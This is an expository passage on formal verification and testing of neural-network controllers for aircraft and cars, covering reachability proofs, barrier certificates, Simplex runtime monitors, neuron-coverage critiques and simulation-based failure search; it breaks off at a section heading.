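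Splitting the starting range into 20–22 and 22–24 metres is enough for three steps, because the computed distance stays at or above 2.75 metres. On the fourth step, the computed distance for the nearer half reaches 0 and the proof fails again. Splitting also takes much more computation when there are several state variables, because halving the range of each of five variables gives 32 pieces. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a few simulations to estimate which variable's split would most separate the controller's actions in the two halves, and chooses that variable.

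A verifier can instead keep the relation between distance and speed. Whenever the ReLU is active, $d_{\text{next}} = 0.5\,d + 2$, and a verifier that substitutes this formula gets the true ranges in the table. Some tools do this over several steps by treating the steps as a single network. That network gets deeper with every step, so they can only cover a limited number of steps.

### Small systems in the ARCH competition

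The annual competition ARCH-COMP has a category for these tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, the same 12 as the year before. The organisers deliberately don't rank the tools, so the report mainly surveys what each can do.

The tools differ mainly in how they represent sets. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α-CROWN with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval, to follow the motion between two network outputs. CORA uses a curved generalisation of zonotopes. JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the motion. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as if it acted continuously, but in the benchmarks the network acts at fixed intervals, so immrax's proofs are about a slightly different system.

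One benchmark is a neural-network cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car it controls travels at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car, which suddenly brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. At the rear car's starting speed, this minimum is about 52 metres.

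This requirement isn't very demanding. Under the benchmark's own equations, the gap would still be about 67 metres after five seconds if the rear car held its speed. A proof therefore shows that a tool can keep its over-approximation tight enough to verify 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, but it is weak evidence that the network drives well.

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend, is harder to verify in one respect because the previous advisory determines which of its nine networks runs next. A proof must also cover every acceleration with which the pilot may respond. Each network is small, though, with three inputs and 100 hidden units.

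Many of the starting sets are also tiny. In a benchmark based on a simple car model, the starting position varies by only 0.05 along each axis, and the car travels a distance of about 10. A proof for one such set does not cover the starting positions around it.

### ACAS Xu, searched backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran wanted a proof for ACAS Xu that covered every starting position and speed, so they worked backwards from the collisions. They also changed the system to round the positions, speeds and heading before they reach a network. Each network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so a verifier can run it on each one instead of analyzing its layers.

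The search repeats a few steps:

1. Take a small block of near-collision states, together with the last advisory.
2. Compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if they followed that advisory. For a turn at a constant rate this calculation is exact.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier region. There are five to try, one for each advisory that could have come before. Keep the states where the network really does give the assumed advisory.
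4. Go back another second from the states that remain. If none remain, the system can't reach this block. If the search arrives at a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path from a permitted start to a near collision.

With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 blocks to check.

The assumptions all favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory instantly and exactly. If the networks fail under these assumptions, the cause can't be wind or a slow pilot.

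The search usually found a near collision in the rounded system in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such cases with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still had a near mid-air collision. In one case, a slow aircraft starts turning as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but by then it is too late. In another, the intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight. The system then commands a turn that brings the aircraft back into the intruder's path.

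These networks satisfy the property described earlier that rules out "clear of conflict" when an approaching intruder is straight ahead, where that property applies. The property doesn't constrain the advisories that lead up to that situation or those given when the intruder is behind.

In a third case, after more than two and a half minutes of flight, the advisory switches from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean directly behind, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause. A test of local robustness would probably not reveal it, since a small box around one end of the range doesn't contain the other.

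They also ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations under the same ideal assumptions. Batches averaged 17 unsafe paths when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, the own aircraft's speed never exceeded about 452 feet per second on an unsafe path, but the backward search found an unsafe path with a speed of 881.6 feet per second.

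For fast aircraft the search did produce a proof. With the own speed limited to 1,000–1,200 feet per second and finer rounding, it checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a near collision. The proof has two important limits:

- It covers only the rounded system. An aircraft would have to carry the rounding step on board for the proof to apply to it. Bak and Tran suggest that this could appeal to certifiers, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table.
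- It checks for a near collision only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, so they can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. The authors say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

### A generated camera for a taxiing aircraft

A closed-loop proof for a network that steers by camera also needs the image for each position, and no equation gives it. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a network that generates images. (Sydney Katz led this work, whereas Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

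Their aircraft is a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second along a runway in a flight simulator. Its state has two numbers, the distance $p$ from the centre line in metres and the heading error $\theta$ in radians. A network estimates both from a wing camera's image, and a simple rule turns the estimates into a steering angle:

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

The image generator was trained on 10,000 simulator images as part of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The first is trained to produce images that the second misclassifies. The generator takes $p$, $\theta$ and two extra numbers that account for differences between images at the same position, such as whether a centre-line dash is visible. The generator and the steering network together form a single network that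 takes four numbers instead of an image, and existing verifiers can handle it.

They divided the states into $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause in each. They then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts almost anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. The analysis was inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft pointed outwards, where it probably has too little room to turn. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

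As with a simulator, the proof covers only images the generator can produce. The authors therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one and found mostly small differences. But the generator learned from these images, so the measurement doesn't show how well it would cover new ones. The training images come from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, and the authors left other weather and times of day to later work.

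Some changes to the generator also made the proof easier. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the original images were 200 by 360 pixels and in colour, while the verified ones are 8 by 16 and greyscale. The first generator was too hard to analyse, so Katz and colleagues used a smaller network that imitates it. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs after their first verification results exposed strange images at its edges. They report that this barely affected the match with the training images, but a real camera might also produce strange images, and the proof no longer covers those cases.

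A new image can also be very close to a generated one and still make the network steer differently. For the proof to cover such images, the network would have to be locally robust around every generated image. The authors planned to study this combination.

### Emergency braking by camera

The same method has since been applied to a car. In a benchmark introduced by Cai and colleagues, one network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a simulated camera image of 32 by 32 pixels, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. The starting states cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into a grid of 10,000 cells.

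In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided every cell of the greyscale version, including the 38% that the earlier method had left undecided. For the colour version, they trained a new kind of generator whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of those conditions. The taxiing generator's extra inputs, by contrast, have no direct physical meaning.

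| Generated images | Method | Cells proven safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

More than a third of the cells contain a collision, but most of these collisions are weak evidence of how well the networks perform. Under full braking, the car decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. By this calculation, nearly a third of the starting states are too close for any controller to prevent a collision.

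Backward analysis proved 3,774 of the 6,536 greyscale cells, more than any other part of the method. It uses a forward calculation for the first part of the journey and a backward one from the collision states to show that the car can't reach them in the time left. This helps because neither calculation's errors build up over the whole journey.

For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's distance network, which uses attention layers, with a convolutional one that is easier to verify. In a separate trial of about 10 GPU-hours, their method proved 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 metres against 0.38 for the convolutional network.

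Their generator matches simulated images more closely than the earlier generators do, with far fewer parameters. They say that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it only on simulated images.

### Certificates that cover all future steps

The step-by-step method usually proves safety for a limited time. A barrier certificate can remove the limit. It is a function $B$ that gives every state a number, with zero as a border that the system can't cross. If $f(x)$ is the state that follows $x$ when the network is in control, $B$ has to meet three conditions:

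$$
\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every starting state}\\
B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state}\\
B(f(x)) &\le 0 && \text{whenever } B(x) \le 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The system starts on the permitted side and each step keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In continuous time, the third condition becomes $\nabla B(x)\cdot F(x) < 0$ wherever $B(x)=0$. Here $F(x)$ is the direction in which the state moves, so the condition requires motion at the border to point back toward the permitted side.

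For the car and the wall, $B(d) = 4 - d$ works. It is at most −16 at the start and at least 4 in a crash. If $d \ge 4$, the next distance is $0.5\,d + 2$, which is also at least 4. This proves that the car never hits the wall, however long it drives, whereas interval arithmetic failed after three seconds.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles down. It works like a measure of height, and the system always moves downhill towards a target state $x^*$:

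$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; V(f(x)) < V(x) \;\text{ for } x \ne x^*$$

With a target of 4 metres, $V(d) = |d-4|$ halves every second, so the car approaches a distance of 4 metres from the wall. This holds only for $d \ge 4$, because a car that starts closer stays where it is and $V$ doesn't fall. A Lyapunov proof must therefore specify the region of starting states it applies to.

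A suitable certificate function is hard to guess for a complicated system, so researchers train a second network to be one. For the car and the wall, a shifted version of the earlier absolute-value network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d-4) + \mathrm{ReLU}(4-d)$, can serve as the Lyapunov function. Training samples many states and penalises the second network wherever it breaks a condition. A verifier then combines the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate into one large function and searches for a state that breaks a condition. If it finds one, researchers add that state to the training data and repeat the process.

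If a sound verifier finds no counterexample, the certificate is valid no matter how it was trained. Failing to train a valid certificate does not show that the system is unsafe. Lyapunov functions are also hard to verify close to the target, where $V$ and its decrease are both almost zero, so even a tiny error in a bound is enough to make the proof fail. Verifiers therefore commonly exclude a small region around the target.

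Most systems with verified neural certificates are small, such as a pendulum, a path-following vehicle, or a drone moving in a vertical plane. Their states consist of a handful of numbers, which most of the controllers receive directly as input. Controllers that use camera images instead have the same problem as the taxiing aircraft.

A person can also supply the certificate. Users of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, can state a condition that always holds, and the program checks the proof. The condition serves the same purpose as a barrier. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies KeYmaera X to a car with a neural controller.

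### A monitor that can overrule the network

With runtime assurance, engineers verify a simple monitor and a simple backup controller instead of the network. The monitor checks each action before the vehicle carries it out, and the backup controller takes over if the action might be unsafe. The basic design, called Simplex, predates its use with neural networks.

The braking car in the benchmark by Cai and colleagues can serve as an example. Its backup is full braking at $b = 7.93$ metres per second squared, which stops the car within $v^2/(2b)$ metres. Suppose the monitor runs every $\delta = 0.05$ seconds and lets the network choose the braking force only if

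$$d - v\delta > \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

This car never accelerates, so it can still stop in time after the next step, whatever the network does and however large it is. At 20 metres per second, the monitor takes over about 26 metres from the obstacle. Once the car is braking fully, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink by equal amounts, so the car stops short of the obstacle.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, state what such a design needs in general:

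- The check is sound, meaning that any action it approves really is safe.
- There is a set of states in which a safe backup action always exists and keeps the vehicle inside the set. The vehicle starts in this set.
- The vehicle operates within the conditions for which engineers proved the first two points.

The second requirement is much like a barrier certificate for the backup controller. In their design, when the monitor rejects an action, it first sends its constraints back to the driving software and requests a new proposal. The backup acts only if that proposal also fails. They prove that the final action is always safe. The proof takes a few lines, because every possible choice has either passed the check or is assumed to be safe. Nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the three requirements.

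On a wet road, for instance, the car might decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared. It would then need 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a monitor that waits until 26 metres would act far too late. The proof would still be correct for a dry road, but it would not apply to a wet one.

The monitor must also know the distance to the obstacle without relying on the network. Bansal and colleagues use lidar with a conventional algorithm that groups nearby measurements into objects. Earlier work had proved that this algorithm detects any obstacle at distance $x$ whose height is at least $kx + b$. Here $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Shorter obstacles must therefore be closer before detection is guaranteed, which limits how fast the car may drive. The guarantee covers whether an obstacle exists but not what it is, so the monitor can't distinguish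 a pedestrian from a post.

In the earlier version, the only override was a full stop, which made the car overcautious even when its networks worked properly. In the new design, the monitor can use the network's lane boundaries, which safety standards normally forbid. The justification is that neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output, and that a wrong lane could already mislead the planner without any monitor. But both functions may use the same sensors, so they may not fail independently, for example when fog affects both.

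Runtime checks remain a small part of the research. Of the 181 papers Azaiez and colleagues reviewed, 24 were on runtime verification, while 130 used model checking, which explores every behaviour of a model at design time. The number of papers on runtime verification has increased substantially since 2013.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) study a robot that inspects a nuclear store. A supervising controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and halts it at a higher one. They check a model of the robot's behaviour at design time for correct logic and for the probability of failures. They describe monitors that would detect, during operation, when the sensors no longer behave as the proof assumed, but they carry out only the design-time part. Halting works as a backup for a robot on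 the ground, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup controller needs a safety proof for continued flight.

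## Tests of the network on its own

Engineers can run a camera network on recorded images even if the network is far too large for the proofs in earlier sections. They usually start with held-out data, records with known correct answers that they set aside before training. In offline testing like this, the network's output never moves a vehicle, so it doesn't affect the next image.

Much of the research uses a dataset that Udacity, an online education company, released for a 2016 challenge to predict a human driver's steering angle from a dashboard camera. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) ran three networks from the challenge, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, on the dataset's 5,614 test images. The average errors were only 0.9, 1.4 and 1.0 degrees, respectively. But the images are consecutive frames from one video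 at 20 frames per second, so the test covers less than five minutes of driving, all in sunshine.

An average also hides rare errors. Suppose a network is off by 0.9 degrees in every frame except for one second, when it is off by 25 degrees. The car might leave the road in that second, yet the average error rises only from 0.90 to 0.99 degrees. Engineers can report errors separately for categories such as night, rain or pedestrians, but only if they have thought of the category and have enough images of it. Researchers therefore looked for a way to measure what a test set leaves out without relying on a list of categories.

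### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software use code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. This is no help with a network, since almost any image runs every line of its code. *DeepXplore* (2017) counted neurons instead of lines. For a test set $T$ and a threshold $t$, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|}$$

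Here $N$ is the set of all neurons, and $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for image $x$, rescaled so that the outputs in each layer run from 0 to 1. Take a single layer with four neurons:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Parked car | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian, whom the network misses | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
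| Random noise | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the image of the empty road covers neurons 1 and 3, and the parked car adds neuron 2, which brings coverage to 75%. The pedestrian image adds no coverage, although it exposes a dangerous failure. The noise image raises coverage to 100%. A tester who kept only the images that increase coverage would therefore keep the noise and discard the pedestrian image.

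The result also depends on the threshold. For the first two images alone, coverage is 100% at a threshold of 0 and 50% at 0.75. The range is wider in real networks. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured DAVE2, a steering network of Nvidia's design, on sets of 100 unmodified road images. Coverage was 78% at a threshold of 0 and 0.7% at 0.75. (Their printed formula counts a neuron only if it is active for every image. This looks like a slip, since the DeepXplore paper requires only one.)

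### DeepGauge and surprise adequacy

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) points out that a few images can be enough to saturate neuron coverage. Once saturated, the metric can't distinguish a good test set from a poor one. *DeepGauge* (2018) proposed finer criteria, three of which compare each neuron's test outputs with the range of outputs it produced on the training data. If that range is 0 to 10, for example, test outputs of 1 and 3 fall inside it and an output of 12 falls above it.

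- **k-multisection coverage** divides the range into $k$ equal sections and counts those that the tests reach. With five sections, the outputs 1 and 3 reach two, or 40%.
- **Neuron boundary coverage** counts the two regions outside the range. The output 12 reaches the upper one, which gives 50%. If the neuron is a ReLU, it can't go below 0, so 50% is also the maximum.
- **Strong neuron activation coverage** counts only the upper region, so here it is 100%.

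The other two criteria compare neurons within a layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test, and top-k neuron patterns counts the different combinations of these neurons. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also evaluates a version of modified condition/decision coverage, a criterion from avionics software. Roughly, this version requires pairs of tests in which one neuron switches on or off, the others in its layer stay as they were, and a neuron in the next layer switches as a result.

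Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, measures how much a new image differs from the training images in the neuron outputs it causes. Let $a(x)$ be the list of these outputs for image $x$. For a classifier, one version of the score is

$$\frac{\|a(x) - a(x_1)\|}{\|a(x_1) - a(x_2)\|}$$

where $x_1$ is the closest training image in the class that the network predicts for $x$, and $x_2$ is the training image of any other class that is closest to $x_1$. If the two distances are 3 and 4, the score is 0.75. A higher score means that the image lies closer to, or beyond, the border with another class. A second version estimates how rare the outputs are among the training images, and it also works for steering angles.

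Scores for single images help engineers decide which new recordings a person should label first, although random noise would also score as very surprising. To get a coverage figure for a whole test set, testers divide the range of scores into buckets and count how many the set reaches. They choose the number of buckets and an upper limit, so this figure is as adjustable as neuron coverage.

### Generated images and metamorphic testing

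Generating new images is easy, but each one needs a test oracle. DeepXplore, the tool introduced with neuron coverage, compares several networks trained for the same task. It changes the lighting in an image or covers part of it, using gradients to increase both disagreement between the networks and neuron coverage, and keeps the image if at least one network disagrees with the others. It found thousands of errors in image classifiers, steering networks and malware detectors. Using disagreement as the oracle misses any mistake that all the networks share. It can also raise false alarms about steering, where two slightly different angles may both be fine.

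Metamorphic testing needs only one network. Its oracle is a relation between two runs, for example that adding fog should not change the steering angle $f(x)$ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$|f(\mathrm{fog}(x)) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

With a tolerance of 2 degrees, a network that steers 5 degrees in clear air passes if it steers 5.8 in fog and fails if it steers −10. The test compares the two outputs, so it doesn't require the correct angle. *DeepTest* (2017) applied this idea to three networks from the Udacity challenge. It blurred, shifted, rotated and stretched images, added rain and fog, and reported thousands of erroneous outputs.

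The next year, DeepRoad, by Mengshi Zhang and colleagues, replaced such simple effects with a generative adversarial network that redraws a road scene in rain or snow. It again found thousands of inconsistent steering angles in networks from the challenge. Unlike the other two tools, it did not use neuron coverage to guide the search.

These counts include false alarms, though nobody knows how many. When Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the published code of DeepXplore and DeepTest, it turned many of the driving scenes completely white but kept their original steering angles. No driver could steer from a white image, so a wrong angle there is not evidence of a fault in the network.

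A realistic image can also cause a false alarm if the change alters the correct output. Shifting the image sideways simulates a car that is off-centre in its lane, and the network should then steer back. Thick fog shouldn't change the steering much, but the car should slow down, so the relation above would be wrong for a network that controls speed.

Testers can sometimes build the expected change into the relation. For instance, if they mirror the image, the steering angle should change sign. That works on an empty road, but if there are other cars, the mirrored scene shows traffic on the wrong side. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023) argues that testers should treat small pixel distortions differently from natural changes to the image. Neither alters a person's judgement, but they have different mathematical properties.

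Metamorphic tests miss errors too. A network that steers equally far left in clear weather and in fog satisfies the relation even if the road bends to the right.

### Whether coverage predicts failures

The early evidence for neuron coverage was indirect. *DeepTest* found that coverage changed with the steering angle and differed between left and right turns. *DeepXplore* found that including coverage in the search made the generated images more varied. Neither result shows that a test set with higher coverage finds more failures.

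Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, explained why structural coverage might not work for neural networks. Code coverage assumes that inputs which run the same path mostly succeed or fail together, so one test per path is informative. In a network, adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define, alongside inputs that the network handles correctly. Natural images are very sparse in that space. Li and colleagues therefore suspected that earlier tools had found failures because they searched for adversarial examples, and that coverage itself contributed little. In their experiments with natural images, a test set's coverage did not correlate with its number of misclassified images. The paper was short and its results were preliminary, but larger studies soon followed.

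*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared 25 metrics on 100 networks and found that improving coverage did not make the networks more robust. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) retrained networks on images from a coverage-guided tool. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage rose but the quality measures did not improve with it. The tool was also less effective than projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit per pixel.

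Adding images to a test set tends to increase both coverage and the number of failures, which can create a misleading correlation between the two. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) therefore fixed the test set size at 1,000 images. In general, none of the five structural criteria it studied had even a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial images in the set. Ordinary images raised coverage about as much as adversarial ones, and sometimes more.

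Harel-Canada and colleagues tried to raise coverage. They used two attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner (CW), which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's output. They modified both by adding a term that rewards more even activity within a layer. They varied the term's weight and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, two of them for steering. They counted each successful attack as a defect. For steering, they divided the angles into 2-degree intervals, so an attack could succeed by moving the output into a different interval.

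Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds give 64 correlations between coverage and attack success. Only two were strongly positive (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative. The table shows results for the steering networks and for the digit classifier that produced both strong positives. Some values are not statistically significant.

| Network | Attack | $t=0$ | $t=0.2$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.75$ |
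|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE2 | CW | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.21 |
| DAVE2 | PGD | 0.30 | −0.16 | −0.45 | −0.34 |
| DAVE2-N (steering) | PGD | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| FCNet10 (digits) | CW | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| FCNet10 (digits) | PGD | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0.14 |

For the digit classifier, changing only the threshold moves the correlation from −0.67 to 0.76, and both strong positive correlations disappear with the other attack. A measure this unstable is of little use to someone who has to pick one threshold in advance.

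The negative values are harder to interpret. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average without the added term, and 35% with the term at its highest weight. But the term competes with the attack for the same pixels, so some of this drop probably comes from the method of raising coverage and not from coverage itself. The experiment is good evidence against using coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence that high coverage is a bad sign in a test set collected on the road.

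Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and the network's answers less varied. In one suite for a digit classifier, which started with 30 images of each digit, raising coverage by about 40% led the network to classify 45% of the images as an 8. Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so turning other digits into an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe a related problem in driving, where one neuron might detect vehicles and another stop signs. A single image with both covers both neurons, and testing either one alone then adds no further coverage.

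### Replies to the critics

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a 2022 paper, claims to refute the experiments by Li and colleagues. It measures which combinations of input values appear in one dataset but not in another, and reports that this does relate to errors on natural data. The paper argues that the input is simply the network's first layer. But Li and colleagues were criticising criteria based on the neurons inside the network, and the result doesn't support those criteria.

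Other defenders changed the criteria. *NPC* (2022) follows the neurons that matter most to a decision through the layers and counts the paths that tests cover. Its two criteria correlated strongly with the variety of the network's answers for every model when suites had 500 images, but some correlations were negative when suites had 100. Harel-Canada and colleagues also used suites of 100 images, so noise may explain part of their mixed results.

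In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accepted that existing criteria show little correlation with the quality of a test set. They proposed NLC, which describes how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed instead of treating each neuron separately. In one check, they compared an ordinary test set with a set a tenth of its size, made of perturbed images that the network still classified correctly. They reasoned that the ordinary set should score higher, and only NLC ranked the two that way.

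*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) disputes this reasoning. A test set that contains only edge cases may reveal many faults and still have low coverage, so the number of faults a test set reveals can't show whether a coverage score is right. The paper supports this with an experiment on mutants, which are copies of a network with deliberately introduced faults that stand in for real ones.

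This argument also weakens the critics' experiments, because in most of them the critics too judged coverage by its relation to adversarial examples. But if coverage isn't supposed to predict failures, its defenders need some other reason for engineers to want more of it. That reason is hard to find for neuron coverage, because many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so covering one does not correspond to testing any particular ability.

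No replacement has become standard. The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* cites several other criteria, including HashC, HeatC and DeepPath. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers and identified seven needs, including more comprehensive testing criteria.

### The same networks offline and online

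Even a perfect set of images would leave out the effect of the network's own mistakes. To measure this effect, Ul Haq and colleagues tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda offline and online in a commercial driving simulator. They generated 90 scenarios that varied the road, weather, buildings and traffic. In the offline test, each network received images from a simulated drive along the correct path and passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the online test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

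| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 | 60% |

Of the 194 offline passes, 150 (77%) were followed by a failure online. In one of these cases, the offline error was below 1 degree in every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre online. The offline images always show the road from the correct position, so an error in one image does not affect the next. Online, small errors add up, and the network has to steer from positions it may never have seen in training.

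The offline and online tests disagree partly because the offline pass mark uses an average and the online one uses the largest deviation. A stricter offline limit would catch more failures, but the paper reports that halving it changes the counts and not the conclusion. The correlation between the two measurements, which doesn't depend on the limits, was below 0.5 for all three networks. The networks are also old, were trained on a small dataset, and failed 83% of the online runs. The percentages would probably be different for a modern driving system, but its errors can build up in the same way.

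An offline failure was far more informative. Of the 76 offline failures, 74 also occurred online, and in the other two the road was too short for the car to drift over the limit. Engineers can therefore use offline tests to reject a network before running simulations, which take up to half an hour of computing per scenario.

The study also looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, under which an offline result could replace a simulation. It used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. The best rule for predicting when the two results would agree was right only about 71% of the time, and the rules differed from one network to the next.

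Passing an offline test is evidence that the network's individual outputs are usually close to correct on images like those in the test. Passing a metamorphic test also supports the claim that particular changes to those images have little effect on the output. High neuron coverage adds very little support for either claim. To support a claim that the car stays in its lane, engineers have to test the network while it is steering.

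## Searching for failures in simulation

A network can steer a simulated car thousands of times without hurting anyone, but each run may take minutes, and a scenario with ten parameters has far too many combinations to simulate. A test generator applies falsification to the closed loop by using the results of earlier runs to decide what to simulate next.

A test generator needs a list of scenario parameters with permitted ranges, a simulator that runs the whole system, a score that falls as danger rises, and a search method that proposes new parameter values.

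### A pedestrian behind a parked van

In the earlier scenario of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, the search can vary three parameters:

- the car's speed $v$, from 8 to 14 metres per second
- the distance $d$ from the car to her crossing point when she appears, from 25 to 45 metres
- her walking speed $w$, from 1 to 2 metres per second

She walks 1.5 metres to reach the car's lane and stops there. The car's network detects her only once she is in the lane, and the car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The gap that remains when the car stops is

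$$g = d - \frac{1.5\,v}{w} - \frac{v^2}{16}$$

A negative gap means the car hits her. The property requires a gap of at least 1 metre. Nobody has such a formula for a real system, so the generator must run the simulator to get each score.

| Run | $v$ | $d$ | $w$ | Gap (m) | Origin of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 1.5 | 23.75 | random |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 1.5 | 9 | random |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 1.2 | 14 | random |
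| 4 | 12 | 40 | 1.0 | 13 | random |
| 5 | 12 | 30 | 1.0 | 3 | run 2, with $w$ from run 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 40 | 1.5 | 19 | run 2, with $d$ from run 4 |
| 7 | 10 | 30 | 1.0 | 8.75 | run 5, with a random change to $v$ |
| 8 | 12 | 26 | 1.0 | −1 | run 5, with a random change to $d$ |

An evolutionary search keeps the runs with the lowest scores, here runs 2 and 4, and mixes their values. It then makes small random changes to the best result. In run 8, the vehicle hits the pedestrian at 4 metres per second. About 2.3% of the combinations in these ranges violate the property, so a purely random search would take about 43 runs on average to find a violation.

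The example is an easy case for the search, because the danger rises steadily with speed and an engineer could test the most dangerous combination of settings directly. A real network might miss pedestrians only when they are at one distance and in front of a pale van. A search that follows falling scores can then settle on a near miss and never find the crash. Larger random changes make this less likely but require more simulation runs.

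### Choosing a score

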